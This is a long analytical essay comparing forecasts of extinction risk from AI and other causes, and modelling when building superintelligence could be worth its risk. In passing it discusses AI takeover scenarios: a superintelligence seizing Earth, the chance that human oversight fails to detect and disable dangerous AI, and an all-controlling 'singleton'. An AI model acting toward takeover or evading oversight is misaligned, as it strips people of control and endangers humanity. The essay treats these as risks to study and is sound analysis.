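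Ord's estimates and the Metaculus forecasts both put the risk from AI above the risk from everything else combined. The tournament's experts split the risk about evenly between AI and other causes. Only the 2008 survey puts the risk from other causes at several times the risk from AI, and more than a third of that non-AI risk comes from nanotechnology. Ord later placed nanotechnology in a group of five dangers with a combined risk of 2%.

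The superforecasters' 0.6% is also less reliable than it looks. Their medians for nuclear war (0.074%), natural and engineered pathogens (0.012%) and natural disasters such as asteroids (0.004%) add up to only 0.09%. The organisers asked about the total separately, so the remaining half a percentage point may reflect dangers that nobody named, or the forecasts may just be inconsistent. If we count only the named dangers, superforecasters considered AI about four times as likely to cause extinction as all the others combined.

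Ord's background risk has a similar gap, since more than half of it comes from the unforeseen dangers and the group of five. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But AI could also make some of them arrive sooner by speeding up research on pathogens or nanotechnology. Subtracting the AI risk doesn't account for either effect, because the forecasters were imagining a world that keeps developing AI.

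If the background risk is spread evenly over time, waiting thirty years to build superintelligence would expose humanity to a risk of about 5% using the 2008 figures, 2.3% using Ord's, 1.2% using the experts' and 0.2% using the superforecasters'. Only the 2008 figure is as large as the same source's estimate of the risk from AI.

The AI column also understates the risk of going ahead, because its forecasts average in futures where nobody builds very powerful AI this century. Someone deciding whether to build it needs to know the risk if people succeed. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from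 2% to 6%. The later question covered extinction from any cause, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

Some pessimists, like Bach, mean the collapse of civilisation rather than extinction. The tournament's closest measure was the chance that more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people today, dies within five years. The experts put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 20%, with 12% for AI, and the superforecasters put it at 9%, with 2% for AI. Without AI, the risk is about 9% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters, so the two groups largely agree about the other dangers. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, at 4%. A disaster on that scale would be worse than any war in history, but civilisation might well recover.

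### Forecasts of the risk from AI alone

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask only about AI, so they can't show whether humanity's prospects without it are poor. The largest, in 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

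The wording matters here too, because these forecasts cover more than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that, in the same survey, 38% of researchers asked to suppose that AI comes to outperform humans at every task gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

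Two newer sets of estimates add little independent evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a version of the question the researchers had answered. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, but these people had chosen to attend, so the result mostly shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the original question. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. Kauk warns that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that experts agree.

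### Building an estimate from survival stories

Most people who give a number for AI risk don't show how they arrived at it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, break the question into four ways humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
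- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of that, estimate the chance that each one fails, assuming that the ones before it have already failed, and multiply the four numbers. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an "alignment fan" who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance of destruction is then

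0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Giving each story a 50% chance produces an answer of 6.25%, while 10% each produces 66% and 90% each produces one in ten thousand. These inputs are only illustrative, so the method is mainly useful for finding where people disagree.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the estimate should be at least 5%, because each story of how humanity survives AI has serious problems. The amount of money and talent going into AI makes a technical plateau doubtful. A lasting ban would require every country to stop competing to build AI, though each has reasons to continue. Powerful AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources, or over people's attempts to control them. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, even as the systems keep changing. Even someone who is 80% sure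 of a plateau must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success to keep the overall risk below 5%.

A critic can dispute any of these steps. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, in effect defends a technical plateau, at least for the foreseeable future. Klainerman accepts that AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics but argues that this does not show it can keep improving itself without new ideas from humans. Cappelen and colleagues reply to such doubts that millions of AI systems of merely human ability could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They also consider a period of a few thousand years, which leaves plenty of time for new ideas. Their result is not directly comparable with the forecasts for 2100, because it covers this longer period and counts a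 drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction.

The first two stories don't apply to someone deciding whether to build superintelligence, because the question assumes that building it is possible, and a person who argues for building it can't also count on a ban for protection. Without those stories, the alignment fan's risk is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, compared with the headline figure of 22%. The risk for someone who gives each story a 50% chance is 25%, compared with 6.25%.

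### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody can build a track record in predicting human extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the 2022 results, points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, concedes in an interview that researchers do not know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

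According to a comment under the Institute's announcement, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") than when asked for percentages. An Institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this.

The choice of experts also matters. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually interested in the subject. But one superforecaster who was worried about AI recalled meeting no one in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Even that expertise may not be enough to judge the risk, since Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on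 Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety.

Forecasters have a poor record on the pace of AI. By 2025, the Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than most participants expected on three other tests, and the superforecasters were again further off than the experts. The superforecasters had given the scores that the models achieved a 9.3% chance on MATH (competition problems), compared with the experts' 21.4%. The two groups' figures were 7.2% and 25% on MMLU (general knowledge), and 20.1% and 43.5% on QuALITY (understanding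 long texts).

The tournament's results don't support the conclusion that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how worried they were about extinction.

If AI is arriving faster than forecasters expected, there is less time to make it safe. That is a reason to raise estimates of the risk from AI, but not from asteroids or a nuclear war that AI plays no part in. Correcting the forecasters' best-documented mistake, underestimating the speed of AI progress, therefore raises AI's share of the total risk but not the risk in a future without AI.

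More debate may not resolve the disagreement. In a later study, the Institute brought together two groups of 11 people whose views on AI risk it expected to clash. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Many hours of discussion barely changed these estimates. The answer to the most informative short-term question they could find would probably narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point by 2030. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction and the death of half of humanity. Many of the sceptics' doubts therefore seem to be about when AI will become dangerous rather than whether it will.

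### Whether any forecast makes survival hopeless

None of these forecasts supports calling survival hopeless this century. Even the most pessimistic puts humanity's chance of reaching 2100 without AI at about 85%. If the background risk were three times Ord's estimate, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years would still be about 78%.

Few forecasters have looked much further ahead. Ord gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually reaching something close to its best possible future. That estimate includes the danger from AI, which he considers the largest single risk of the coming century.

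One could reasonably argue that all these forecasts are guesswork, but distrusting them does not make the danger greater. Long-term pessimists would need a reason to think the background risk will stay high for many centuries, and polls about the year 2100 cannot provide one.

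## Models of survival over many centuries

Forecasts for this century can't show how long humanity would last if the danger continued, so philosophers and economists have modeled later centuries. Thorstad's model extends work by Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski. People often believe both that humanity faces a very high existential risk, say 20% per century, and that reducing this risk is therefore astronomically valuable. Thorstad concludes from the model that the first belief undermines the second.

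### The simple model

Thorstad's fullest account of the model, *High risk, low reward*, begins with three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, *r*. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value happens afterwards. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)ⁱ, and the expected value of the future is

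*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If *r* is 1%, it is worth 99 centuries.

Now suppose someone can remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it secures this century, worth *v*, and the chance of everything after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the expected gain is

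*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain from halving this century's risk does not depend on the level of risk, which cancels out. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk gains the same amount, because it raises the chance by only one point but survival is worth fifty centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only one century's worth.

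If we measure changes in risk in percentage points instead of fractions, pessimism makes protection less valuable, because extinction takes away less when humanity's prospects are worse. Removing one point of risk gains a twentieth of the value of a century when *r* is 20% and the value of a whole century when *r* is 1%. Adding a point loses the same amounts. This result gives some support to premise 3, that a real risk of extinction is acceptable when the alternative is hopeless, though Thorstad does not use it to defend gambling with AI.

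That support concerns future generations. A short future for the species does not make the lives of people now alive less valuable, and Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent catastrophe may be worth their cost for their sake alone.

### Changing the assumptions

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and live better. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth, in multiples of the present century's value:

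| Value of successive centuries | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 … | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| 1, 8, 27, 64 … | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds the least value when risk is high, because the civilisation will probably end before the best centuries. The last row might describe settlers spreading out from Earth in all directions at a steady speed.

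Exponential growth in the value of each century can overturn the result. At 20% extinction risk per century, the expected value of the future is infinite if each century is worth at least 25% more than the one before, even though extinction is certain. This requires growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad replies that no such growth can last. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and wellbeing does not rise in proportion to income.

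A single large jump in value is harder to dismiss. If every century after this one were worth a thousand times as much as the present one, a 10% cut in a 20% risk would be worth about 80 present centuries. The jump would make extinction a much greater loss without increasing how long humanity could expect to survive.

Thorstad also considers an action that removes a fraction *f* of the risk in every century. The gain is then *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. At 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut gains about half a century's worth of value, and a permanent 90% cut gains 45 centuries' worth. The gain becomes enormous only as the cut approaches 100%. The cut also has to be permanent, since removing all risk for the next ten centuries gains only ten centuries' worth.

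Removing one danger achieves less when others remain. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recalculates Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what it costs to reduce the risk from biological catastrophes. In one of their models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. When Thorstad includes a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. Similarly, an AI that ended pandemics would add less to humanity's future if every other danger remained.

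### How far and how fast risk must fall

The time of perils hypothesis drops the assumption of constant risk. In Thorstad's version, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level, *r*ₗ, for ever. The chance of getting through the dangerous period is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, and the value of the future is a weighted average of a dangerous future and a safe one:

[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ.

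With a risk of 20% per century during the perils, this formula gives the following values, in centuries' worth:

| | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1 in 70,000 |
| Future value if risk falls to 1% | 65 | 35 | 14 | 4 |
| Future value if risk falls to 0.1% | 641 | 330 | 111 | 4 |
| Future value if risk falls to 0.01% | 6,401 | 3,279 | 1,077 | 4 |

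A very valuable future therefore requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both will probably have long and happy lives if they survive that period. The first should put great effort into surviving, but the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

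To last for a billion years, humanity needs a far lower risk still. Thorstad points out that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires an average risk below about two in a million per century.

A gradual fall in risk can also give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely, as long as the fall continues. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and then declines smoothly forever. If it halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of never going extinct. If it halves every five centuries, the chance is 19%, and if it halves every ten centuries, 4%. Thorstad acknowledges that models with a declining risk may need slightly weaker assumptions, but asks what would justify assuming a decline if technology causes the risk and keeps advancing quickly.

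On the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad objects more generally that few quantities in nature rise for a while, suddenly drop almost to nothing and stay there forever. Without a specific reason to expect this of extinction risk, Thorstad would give the time of perils hypothesis a chance of less than one in a million. That seems too harsh, because a permanent risk of 20% per century would also be strange. Humanity could not have survived for 200,000 years at that level, so it would mean that the risk jumped recently and will never come down. Still, Thorstad is right that the time of perils hypothesis needs a cause for the fall in risk.

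### Space settlement

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought that every surviving civilisation has to spread into space. Doing so would reduce the risk from disasters that strike settlements independently, but not from those that reach all of them. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. If there were also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that reached every settlement, the total risk would stay above 1% however many settlements people founded.

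Thorstad thinks the greatest dangers could reach every settlement. Settlements would protect humanity well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts this century's risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. People could carry an engineered disease from planet to planet, and "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but people won't live that far apart for many millennia.

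The political scientist Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humanity would survive a catastrophe if only a few settlements did. Distance makes war difficult and leaves little to fight about, which is why Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war. A hostile AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it, and some settlers would leave Earth to escape such dangers. They might cut off all contact, perhaps using a superintelligence of their own to enforce the isolation. Others might give up modern technology.

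Readers of Rendall's post objected that an AI trying to kill everyone would not need a receiver, because sending a killer probe is easier than sending a colony. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. They also argued that life on other planets would depend on advanced technology, which counts against Rendall's suggestion that settlers could survive without it. One reader feared that each new settlement would be another place where somebody could invent a weapon that could destroy all the others. Rendall answered that most scholars who compare attack and defence in war think defenders tend to have the advantage, and that this is especially plausible across interstellar distances.

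Rendall makes a good case that independent settlements would help, but they may come too late. *space case* (2025) casts doubt on whether people will ever settle space. If settlement takes ten centuries, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving that long at 20% risk per century, compared with 90% at 1%. Space settlement is therefore a more promising plan if the risk per century is already fairly low.

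### Growing wisdom

Sagan blamed the danger on technology advancing faster than the wisdom to use it. Ord similarly compares humanity to a young person who may grow up, and hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity would gain such wisdom or virtues soon, or how they would reduce the risk enough. Voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

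Thorstad also tries to put an upper limit on what unity could achieve. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either of them. It would represent twenty times as many as a country with 5% of the world's people. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase in the reason to prevent extinction would be far too small. But this leaves out much of the effect of unity, because countries build nuclear weapons and race to develop AI largely out of fear of one another, and a united world would have less reason to do either. We have no good evidence that the world is about to unite, but if it did, the risk might fall substantially.

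### Richer societies and safety

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a more precise mechanism in 2020. In this model, some workers produce consumer goods, which raise extinction risk, and others produce safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. A well-run society therefore moves more and more workers into safety. The risk rises at first and then falls towards zero, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner warns that this may fail if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

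Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but raises three objections. The dangers that most worry pessimists, AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology more than from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. And the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay, and elections encourage politicians to think only a few years ahead.

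Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model to meet the first objection. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, the hazard rate is

δ = *k A*^α *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety, and *k*, α and β are constants. Better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up more for safety. Because consumption, *C*, equals *Ax*, the hazard can also be written as *k A*^(α−β) *C*^β. If β is greater than α, a society that held its consumption steady and spent all the gains from new technology on safety would become steadily safer.

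Under the best policy, humanity then has a chance of surviving for ever if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. In an illustrative simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then gradually falls towards zero. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever is about 65%, whereas it would be zero if the hazard stayed at 0.1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the pattern easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. But the simulation shows that two futures with the same hazard today can have very different chances of survival.

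The new model still assumes good policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their results. Climate change is a mixed precedent. Thorstad notes that growing wealth will not reduce emissions soon enough to prevent serious harm, though it may prevent the most extreme warming.

The model counts against permanent stagnation, since a world that stopped at today's technology would face today's hazard forever. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. This does not mean that people should hurry to build superintelligence. In the simulation, a ten-year leap in all technologies raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, whereas a race to build AI would advance one dangerous technology ahead of the tools for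 controlling it. If the danger comes from developing a technology, developing it sooner may raise, lower or not change the total risk.

### AI as a permanent protector

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. In the forum post, Thorstad claims only that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's objections and conclude that superintelligence is humanity's one remaining chance of a very long future. This would be a much better argument for premise 1 than a high estimate of this century's risk.

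Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could put civilisation under the control of a single authority, or "singleton", able to manage every existential risk. It might detect dangerous experiments, stop wars and prevent anyone from building a hostile rival. In *extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argues that a benevolent singleton might neutralise the other dangers, and that superintelligence itself may be a danger that humanity has to survive only once. An AI powerful enough to hunt people down on other planets should also be powerful enough to protect them if it were aligned.

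However, the protector would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose it removed every other danger but had a 1% chance per century of a failure that killed everyone. Humanity's future would then be worth 99 centuries, the same as a future without AI and with a 1% extinction risk per century. For a future worth 10,000 centuries, the chance of failure would have to be about 0.01% per century. Software can be copied exactly and restored from backups, which is some reason to expect an AI's goals to stay stable for longer than a human government's. But any mistake in those goals might last just as long. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one such mistake, in which people permanently set an AI's values before anyone realises that rising consumption increases extinction risk, so nobody takes the necessary precautions.

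Alignment might not be enough either. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives people and how easily they could then create dangerous technologies. If many people had obedient superintelligences, extinction risk could still rise, because one person might use theirs to design a pathogen.

To bring the risk down permanently, an aligned AI would therefore have to stop other people from using such power to cause a catastrophe. That would require close surveillance and the means to overrule any government. If the wrong people controlled it, the same system could impose a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Premise 2 therefore requires a superintelligence that not only follows instructions but also prevents disasters for thousands of centuries without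 causing one.

### What would make survival hopeless

If we treat the previous section's estimates of background risk as permanent risks per century, the 2008 conference's 15% implies an expected future of about 6 centuries, Ord's 7% about 13, the tournament experts' 3% about 32 and the superforecasters' 0.6% about 166. All four are far shorter than the roughly 2,000 centuries humans have already survived. The longest is nearly thirty times the shortest, entirely because of different guesses about risk in the present century.

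Treating these figures as permanent extinction rates may also make the future look worse than it is, because Ord's estimate includes catastrophes that people could survive. Rendall points out that a nuclear war might kill most people and destroy civilisation, yet leave survivors whose descendants live on until an asteroid or supervolcano kills them.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate matters even more. Rendall discusses the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If that rate were constant, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which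 gives about 18%. Averaging the rates instead would give only 0.4%. Over long periods, even a modest chance that the hazard is low affects the overall chance of survival far more than the exact size of a high estimate does.

Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that it was a subjective judgement but that 0.5% seemed too low. If there is a 5% chance of a future lasting a million centuries, the expected future is at least 50,000 centuries long, even if humanity dies out almost immediately in the other 95% of cases. Extinction would then destroy an enormous expected future even if it were very likely.

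In these models, long-run survival is hopeless in expected-value terms only if we can be almost sure that the hazard will stay high forever. A 20% risk this century is not enough, because the hazard may fall later. Even certain eventual extinction is not enough, since a constant hazard of 0.1% per century makes extinction certain in the end but still gives a future worth 999 centuries. To establish premise 1, a pessimist would have to show that the danger without superintelligence is high and that nothing else is likely to reduce it.

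## Models weighing AI risk against the other risks to humanity

Even if a pessimist established premise 1, that humanity's outlook without superintelligence is bleak, this would not show how large a transition risk is worth taking or when to take it. The best-known proposal for the size of the risk is Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2%.

### Aaronson's 2%

According to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the 2% figure is usually interpreted to mean that humanity faces so many threats even without advanced AI that the hope of AI saving us justifies a 2% risk of extinction.

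Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, the February 2023 post that introduced the term, connects the two ideas less closely. There the 2% is the risk he might accept in exchange for knowledge, such as what preceded the Big Bang, and he says that "curiosity and wonder" are central to why he wants AI to continue. He discusses the other dangers later in the post, without giving a number. He was pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy long before the recent progress in AI. He does not know whether AI can help with them, but he wants to see what happens when people try. He also worries about well-meant opposition to technology. In his view, the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and so helped to cause the climate crisis.

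Aaronson first estimated the chance that AI would rescue humanity in his next post on the subject, putting it at about 2% or perhaps more, compared with his 2% forecast of extinction. If both chances are 2%, they cancel out, and the case for going ahead rests on AI's other benefits. If the chance of rescue is 3%, going ahead raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Either way, the comparison is between having the AI race and not having it, which leaves out building the same technology later and more safely.

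Aaronson has since become more worried. In *AI safety*, from April 2023, he agreed that a pause would be urgent if AI could become an existential danger between one model and the next, but he was not yet convinced that it could. Two years later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wanted governments to become more cautious and regretted not reaching that position sooner. When a reader suggested that most people would be content with a quick death by AI, he compared this to letting an asteroid hit the Earth and said he owed it to his two children to fight. By September 2026, when he wrote *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he thought Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

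Aaronson did not give a new Faust parameter with any of these changes of mind. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he does say that he would accept a future run by a benevolent superintelligence "in a heartbeat", given the realistic alternatives. That is a judgement about a good outcome, and it leaves open how much risk he would take to get there.

### When to deploy

In 2021, Binder published a simple model of when to build superintelligence, which Bostrom summarises in his paper on the same question. The only goal in the model is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a safe future with an aligned superintelligence.

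Let λ be the background hazard per year. The chance that humanity survives *t* years without superintelligence is then e^(−λ*t*). Let the transition risk start at *p*₀ and fall at a rate δ as safety work proceeds, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−δ*t*). The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−δ*t*)).

Now suppose the transition risk has reached *p*, and consider waiting a little longer. The wait costs humanity λ(1 − *p*) per year, because dying of something else is only a loss in the cases where deployment would have succeeded. It gains δ*p* per year, because the transition becomes safer. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and the best moment to deploy is when they are equal, which happens at

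*p* = λ/(λ + δ).

In Binder's main example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition risk falls by 10% a year. The best time to deploy is when the transition risk has fallen to about 1% (0.001/0.101). If the background hazard is 1% a year instead, that threshold is about 9% (0.01/0.11).

The table shows humanity's overall chance of success if the transition risk starts at 20%:

| Deploy after | Transition risk by then | Success if the background hazard is 0.1% a year | Success if it is 1% a year |
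|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 7% | 92% | 84% |
| 30 years | 1% | 96% | 73% |
| 60 years | 0.05% | 94% | 55% |
| 100 years | 0.001% | 90% | 37% |

With the lower hazard, the best wait is about 30 years, and even a century's delay is better than deploying at once. With the higher hazard, the best wait is about 8 years.

The higher hazard may describe how a single government or company sees its own position. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, even if the risk to the whole species is much lower. It would then be willing to deploy AI at nine times the risk that would be best for humanity. Sharing safety techniques can therefore be dangerous. Suppose a careful developer is on course to deploy a system with a 1% risk, while a frightened government is holding back one with a 12% risk. If the developer publishes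 a technique that cuts the government's risk to 8%, the government may deploy at once.

### Applying the model to the forecasts

The forecasts of background risk from earlier sections can serve as values of λ, if we spread each one evenly over its period. The table gives the highest transition risk at which deploying would be right, for two speeds of safety progress:

| Forecast | Background hazard per year | Limit if transition risk falls 10% a year | Limit if it falls 1% a year | Same source's forecast of AI risk |
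|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 0.17% | 1.7% | 15% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 3% |

All five forecasts, including the very gloomy one from the 2008 conference, favour waiting if safety improves by 10% a year, but three favour deploying now if it improves by only 1%. The last column probably understates the danger of deployment, but the speed of safety progress matters at least as much here as the danger from everything else.

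In an older calculation from the same 2008 survey, the forum post *Differential technological development* concludes that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time exposed to the non-AI risks. This is plausible on the survey's figures, which put the non-AI risk at about three times the AI risk. It is much less plausible on Ord's figures, and it also depends on how much safety work the faster schedule would cut out.

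### Why deployment is eventually right

Binder's model implies that if the background hazard never falls below some floor above zero, humanity should eventually deploy superintelligence, however dangerous the system is. The chance of surviving without it shrinks towards zero over time, whereas deploying it always offers some chance of success, and even a 99% risk of extinction is better than a 100% risk.

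This is the argument from hopelessness in mathematical form, and it is valid given the model's assumptions. But "sooner or later" can be a very long time. If the transition risk is 50% today and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting could make sense for up to 693 years. After that, humanity would have had less than a 50% chance of surviving the wait, so even perfectly safe AI would not justify having waited. If the background hazard has a floor of one in a million per century and stays at that level, the limit is about 69 million years.

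The argument also depends on the hazard never falling below some level above zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where the hazard falls towards zero, humanity had about a 65% chance of surviving for ever. Someone who believed humanity had that chance without superintelligence should never deploy it at an extinction risk above 35%.

### Three assumptions behind the result

Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends all other risk. The previous section gave reasons to doubt this, including that people could misuse obedient systems. Binder also gives no value to the years before deployment, so a thousand good years followed by extinction count the same as extinction tomorrow.

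A formula in Bostrom's paper, which he uses for individual life expectancy, drops both assumptions if we replace the yearly chance of a person dying with the yearly chance of extinction. Let μ be the hazard that remains after success, and let the goal be the longest expected future. The best moment to deploy is then when the transition risk equals

(λ − μ)/(λ + δ).

When μ is zero, this is Binder's rule. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, the limit falls from about 1% to 0.5% when AI removes only half the other danger, and to 0.1% when it removes a tenth. If AI removes none of it, humanity should take no risk for the sake of survival alone.

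Counting the value of the years before deployment makes little difference when safety is improving fast and success would bring a very long future, because a few decades are a tiny part of the total. It matters a great deal when safety is not improving (δ = 0). Binder's rule then permits any risk short of certain extinction, even 99.9%. But at a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect another thousand years without AI. Giving up those years for a one in a thousand chance of success lengthens the expected future only if success would bring more than a million years.

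Binder also assumes that AI development does not itself raise the background hazard. Bostrom thinks systems just short of full superintelligence might raise it by spreading the ability to make new bioweapons, enabling swarms of autonomous drones, or raising the stakes between countries until they go to war. If these systems raised the hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year, the acceptable transition risk would rise from 1% to 9%. Companies could then create a danger and cite it as a reason to build full superintelligence.

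Someone deciding earlier could instead stop before those systems exist and stay at 0.1%. That might slow safety research, since Bostrom expects the fastest progress soon after researchers have the real system to study. If the dangerous systems multiplied both the background hazard and the rate of safety progress by ten, the two effects would cancel in Binder's formula, so the limit would still be about 1%. Humanity would reach it ten times sooner.

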